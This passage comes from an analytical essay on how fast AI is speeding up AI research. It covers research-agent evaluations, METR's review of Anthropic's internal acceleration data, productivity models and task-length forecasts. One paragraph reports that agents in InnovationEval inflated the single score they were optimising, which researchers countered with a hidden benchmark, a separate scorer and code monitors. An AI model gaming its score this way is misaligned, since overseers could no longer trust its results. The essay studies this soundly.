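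The age of the models matters more. The agents in the shadow evaluations and ResearchArena used models that their makers have since replaced, and AI companies often use stronger models internally. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their test with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but they do not appear to have published any results by late November 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 attempted InnovationEval, but their knowledge of SDPO spoiled the test of whether they could discover something similar.

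In November, Hong (2026) tested the newest public models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, along with four others, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Epoch AI is a research institute that studies AI, so the results show only a little about how well the models could invent training methods.

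Agents are also improving quickly. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on InnovationEval than models from a year earlier would have. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents' success rate on four- to eight-hour research tasks rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. Part of that rise may be due to staff changing which tasks they delegate. The failures in July and October can therefore go out of date within months. But an eight-hour task is still far shorter than a project of several months, in which an early mistake can spoil weeks of work.

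### What the successful projects had in common

The agents did best when people gave them a trustworthy score. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in InnovationEval also had scores and achieved little.

| Test | How agents found out whether an attempt worked | Did the result have to be new? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated alignment researchers | Benchmark scores after half an hour of training | No | Progress on all ten faults |
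| InnovationEval | Scores from training runs | Yes | At most 15% of the human gain, after adjustment |
| Shadow evaluations | Their own experiments and AI reviews | Yes | Both papers rejected |
| ResearchArena | Their own experiments and self-review | Yes | None of 117 papers good enough for a top conference |

More computing power doesn't explain the difference either. Training for half an hour with each of 150 methods takes about 75 chip-hours, one-fortieth of what each model had in InnovationEval. But the alignment agents had an easier starting point. They worked on small models with obvious faults and could adapt fixes from published research. In InnovationEval, the agents had to improve on an already strong method, and copying an old idea did not count as a discovery.

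The score also has to be hard to exploit. The agents reported their negative results honestly in the shadow evaluations, where they had no single number to raise, but in InnovationEval they had one and inflated it. Chen and colleagues expected such behaviour, so they hid one benchmark, kept the scoring program separate and had monitors read the code. Without these precautions, some of the winning methods might have been useless.

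These results fit the view that cheap attempts can replace good judgment on some problems, but they also show that this takes a lot of preparation. Before the alignment agents could start, people had to decide which faults mattered, find several tests for each, and make sure the tests measured more than a superficial change. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other benchmarks.

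How much this shortens the gap between an AC and an SAR depends on how much AI research people can prepare in this way. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. Normal Tech expects fast progress on making AI systems more efficient, which is easy to measure, but doubts that this progress will spread to research in general. An AC could easily write the programs for new benchmarks, but somebody would still have to judge whether a higher score meant better research. The agents in the shadow evaluations were bad at that kind of judgment, even when they had reviews that identified the problem.

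## What is measured inside the AI companies

Outside tests show what an agent does with a prepared problem in a few days. AI companies can watch their systems help researchers with real projects for months. Their records should also show how much faster AI improves once people write little code by hand. But the companies choose which figures to publish, and the published figures measure different things.

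### What eight times as much code implies

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged (added to its shared programs) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If people had kept writing as much code by hand as before, an 80 percent share would mean five times as much code in total. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much each, so either Claude's share was nearer 90 percent or people were also writing more themselves.

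Much of the extra code may be worth little. In 2025 Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A reader objected that developers at good companies check what they merge, so the quality of merged code would have to have dropped a lot, though correct code can still be barely useful.

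Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift, about 2.8, assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way gets the most research done. How much code they write then depends both on how fast coding has become and on how useful more code is:

*U* = [β · *g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ − 1)

In these formulas, *U* is researcher uplift, β is the share of time spent on coding before AI (half, in Kwa's estimate), *g* is the factor by which coding has sped up, and *M* is the factor by which code output has risen, which is 8. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and a researcher's other work, such as thinking and planning. Outsiders know neither *g* nor σ, but for each value of σ only one value of *g* fits the eightfold rise. The last column of the table applies the first formula to the case where coding takes no time.

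| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift now | Highest possible uplift from coding help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 times | 32% | 2.80 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 | No limit |

The estimate of present uplift hardly depends on the elasticity. This is partly luck, because Kwa shows that the estimate is least sensitive when output has risen about 7.4-fold. He thinks an elasticity below 0.5 is implausible, because coding would have to be more than 23 times as fast while taking less than 17 percent of researchers' time.

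The highest possible uplift varies much more, and it matters more for the gap between an AC and an SAR. At an elasticity of 0.5, instant coding would raise uplift only from 2.75 to 4. Under Greenblatt's rule for converting labour into research speed, research and development would then go about 2.1 times as fast as without AI, compared with 1.7 times now, so most of the benefit of automated coding would already have arrived. At an elasticity of 0.7, instant coding would make research and development about 3.6 times as fast as without AI. Anthropic could narrow this range by recording the share of their time that its researchers now spend on code.

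Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the rise, because AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period and he has heard that the newer models are not much wordier. But he concedes that people who have no time to read code may let it become bloated. His estimate also excludes any help AI gives with other work. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, uplift would be 3.2.

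### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. According to the extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents and surveys of staff. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though the most sensitive topics were off limits.

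The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Anthropic made as much progress on these benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

| How the pace was estimated | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
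|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same benchmarks, analysed in different ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the wider range in the second row, and the low end of that range is almost no acceleration. METR's staff also disagreed with each other.

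The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure because it could include newer models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. These make a lasting acceleration more likely, although three models in about four months are a small sample. From the public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview brought a single jump and that progress then returned to its old pace.

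The result also depends on progress in the earlier period having been normal. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. If a company with Anthropic's resources would normally have managed 13, the real acceleration is about 1.5 times, not 1.9. METR names an unusually slow start as one reason its estimate may be too high. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. The lower figure of 1.4, which includes those rivals, fits this explanation. But the only secret models METR had access to were Anthropic's, so the comparison presumably leaves out the rivals' latest work.

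METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score. A model can improve at these tasks twice as fast as before while its ability to choose research directions improves at the old rate, or at a rate nobody has measured.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI alone would make it 1.8 times as fast. AI probably contributed less in late 2025, when METR thinks other causes played a large part.

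METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. If so, algorithmic progress must have sped up more than overall progress did. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithmic progress makes up 60 to 80 percent of AI progress, with extra training compute and spending on data making up the rest. If the algorithmic share is 70 percent and the rest grew as before, algorithms would have to improve about 2.3 times as fast as before for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

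If AI caused 80 percent of the extra speed, Greenblatt's rule implies a researcher uplift of about 3.6, which is higher than Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter. AI help may have grown between spring and October, or extended well beyond coding, which could explain the difference. METR's estimates could also be too high, but the rule is too rough for the difference to be strong evidence of that.

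Other causes could also have made algorithms improve faster:

- More experiment compute would help researchers find better algorithms even if training compute grew at its usual rate. Tadepalli considers this a likely cause.
- More spending on research would have a similar effect. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.
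- A single new method can also raise the pace, as reasoning models seem to have done in Epoch AI's earlier data.

A trial could separate these causes, for instance by limiting some teams to older models for a few months, but a company competing with others is unlikely to agree to that. METR instead had to combine measurements, explanations from staff and its own judgment.

METR also looked for obstacles to further acceleration and saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data, training compute or experiment compute would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information.

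The finding doesn't refute the compute view, because that view's strongest predictions are about research with a fixed supply of chips. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's rule would increase research input by about 1.6 times a year even without more labour. If compute grew eightfold in two years while AI raised uplift to 3.5, research input would be about five times as large. AI labour would account for a factor of only two, and the extra chips for the rest. A company growing this way may not hit a compute bottleneck, even if it would soon hit one without the extra chips.

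### Why the twelvefold self-rating is weak evidence

The employees' self-ratings averaged about 12, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In March 2026, the median in Anthropic's own survey was 4. The latest ratings come from interviews and informal Slack polls, which people who get the most from AI may be the most likely to answer.

Redwood Research explains what such claims mean. If AI really made staff four times as productive, Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI help and have its technical employees do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. In the spring, Redwood Research considered a fourfold gain very unlikely. By Greenblatt's rule, a true twelvefold gain in this sense would make research and development go almost four times as fast, about twice the acceleration in the benchmark scores.

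People may also rate how much faster they finish tasks instead of how much more their work is worth. In a METR (2026) survey, engineers and researchers reported a median speed-up of 3 times but an increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Suppose AI helps someone make an interactive chart in one hour instead of twelve. If she would have been willing to spend at most two hours on it without AI, the chart is worth only about two hours of her time. Cunningham calls such jobs Cadillac tasks, and they become more common as AI gets cheaper and better.

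Memory is unreliable too. Participants in the same survey thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. But AI slowed down the experienced developers in METR's trial that spring. The survey covered different people and asked about value, not speed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they give little reason to trust self-ratings.

In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, wording and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

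The rise from 4 to 12 in about seven months may still reflect a real gain. If the same people exaggerate by the same factor each time, the exaggeration cancels out and their productivity has tripled. But Anthropic used both a survey and informal polls, and people may exaggerate more as they use AI for more tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Their agreement allowed METR to publish its conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing material, and the conclusions did depend on it. Anthropic also refused a small number of METR's requests for data.

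Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. Naam called the secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so the secret evidence apparently changed their minds. But Infobae reports that researchers at both METR and Anthropic remain unsure how to interpret it.

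Anthropic's public estimates had been rising. In April it judged that AI was "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress for a sustained period. Its August risk report still put the speed-up at less than double, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR released a review of the August report's section on automated research on the same day as its main assessment. According to KSL, the review found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

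The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it. McCandlish said on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He promised a report within weeks on Anthropic's pace of progress and where it stands against the policy, according to ETV Bharat.

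### Work that Claude leads and OpenAI's research intern

Anthropic also tries to measure how much of its research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so rating errors could affect it.

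The share can rise without AI taking over any work that people used to do. Suppose researchers lead 100 projects, and the company then adds 35 that nobody would have had time for, all led by Claude. Claude now leads 26 percent of the projects, although the researchers still lead the same 100. Whether Anthropic's figure has this problem depends on how Anthropic counts and weights the work.

Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Such extrapolations depend heavily on the assumed curve. A straight line from 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August reaches 50 percent in early 2027, while a standard S-shaped curve reaches it before the end of 2026. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder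 than the first.

Claude leads a quarter of the work but is still far from replacing researchers, since staff told METR that AI mainly assists them. Both findings can be true if people supervise the work Claude leads, or if that work is rarely the most important.

OpenAI made a stronger claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announcing that it had built an "automated research intern" that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities, so even by OpenAI's account it doesn't replace strategic taste. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

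OpenAI's agents need a lot of supervision. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully. By October the agents succeeded at 35 percent of such tasks. If people still had to help with half of those, the agents completed fewer than one in five on their own. That is hard to reconcile with reliable work on tasks lasting several days, though OpenAI's definition of an intern may not require a high success rate.

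### How long a task AI can handle at work

Naam's objection to the forecasts rests on the companies' own records. OpenAI's September post gave success rates from January to July for tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI extended its own chart in November. From these records, Naam estimated the length of task at which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time. He compared it with the length that the index scores of each company's models would predict on METR's benchmark.

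| Company | Task length at 80% success in real work | Prediction from index scores |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | 33 times as long, or about 9 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 times as long, or about 6 hours |

The OpenAI figure already includes a generous correction, since some failures came from ambiguous or impossible requests and from faulty tools.

Part of the difference comes from how people measure a task's length. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the work may be up to ten times as fast. A nine-hour task on the benchmark might therefore take an OpenAI researcher about an hour. That still leaves more than a threefold difference, which probably reflects messier instructions and standards that a benchmark doesn't test.

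The 80 percent standard may also understate how useful AI is. A smooth curve fitted to Naam's 16 minutes and OpenAI's 35 percent success rate on four- to eight-hour tasks suggests that OpenAI's agents succeed half the time on tasks of roughly two hours. A researcher can use an agent that fails half the time if she can quickly tell whether it has failed and has other work to do while it runs. Staff may also give better agents harder tasks, in which case success rates would understate the agents' improvement.

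Naam's figures count strongly against the idea that AI already does whole research projects. A three-month project takes about 500 working hours, which is nearly 2,000 times as long as 16 minutes, or about eleven doublings. At one doubling every four months, AI would need more than three and a half years to reach that length with 80 percent reliability, and Naam thinks real progress is slower. Forecasters who expect an SAR in 2027 will be right only if these task lengths start growing much faster, or if AI can do research well without handling such long tasks reliably.

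But his figures don't contradict METR's finding that AI speeds up progress. Suppose a researcher's 40-hour week consists of 200 tasks of 12 minutes each, and AI gets 160 of them right. If she spends three minutes checking each result and does the 40 failed tasks herself, the week's work takes 18 hours. Her uplift is 2.2, although the AI never worked for more than 12 minutes at a time. By Greenblatt's rule, the same uplift for everyone would make research and development about 1.5 times as fast.

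People who expect a short gap between an AC and an SAR can therefore point out that AI may already have sped up research considerably before any company had an AC. Those who expect a long gap can reply that the researcher in the example still chose all 200 tasks, and that the speed-up doesn't show whether AI is getting better at choosing them. If AI's autonomous contributions become more important, Anthropic's and OpenAI's records should show people correcting AI less often on long tasks and AI choosing more of the tasks itself.
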